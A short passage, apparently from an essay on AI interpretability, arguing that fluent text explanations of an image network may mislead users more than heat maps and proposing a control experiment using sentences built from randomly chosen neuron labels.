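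Neither study tested fluent sentences about images, so they don't show that text persuades people more than a heat map does. Random highlighting is closer to a saliency map than to a label, and the people who gave confident wrong answers in Kim's experiment had seen only maps.

Text may still be the greater risk, because a heat map leaves the viewer to work out what mattered in the highlighted region, while a sentence names one cause and leaves out the alternatives. Lai and Tan's control would be a simple test of this. Some participants would receive sentences built from the correct neuron labels, and others would receive sentences built from labels that fitted the bird but came from randomly chosen neurons. If both groups trusted the network equally, the trust would come from how the sentences read, because only one group would have received information about the network.
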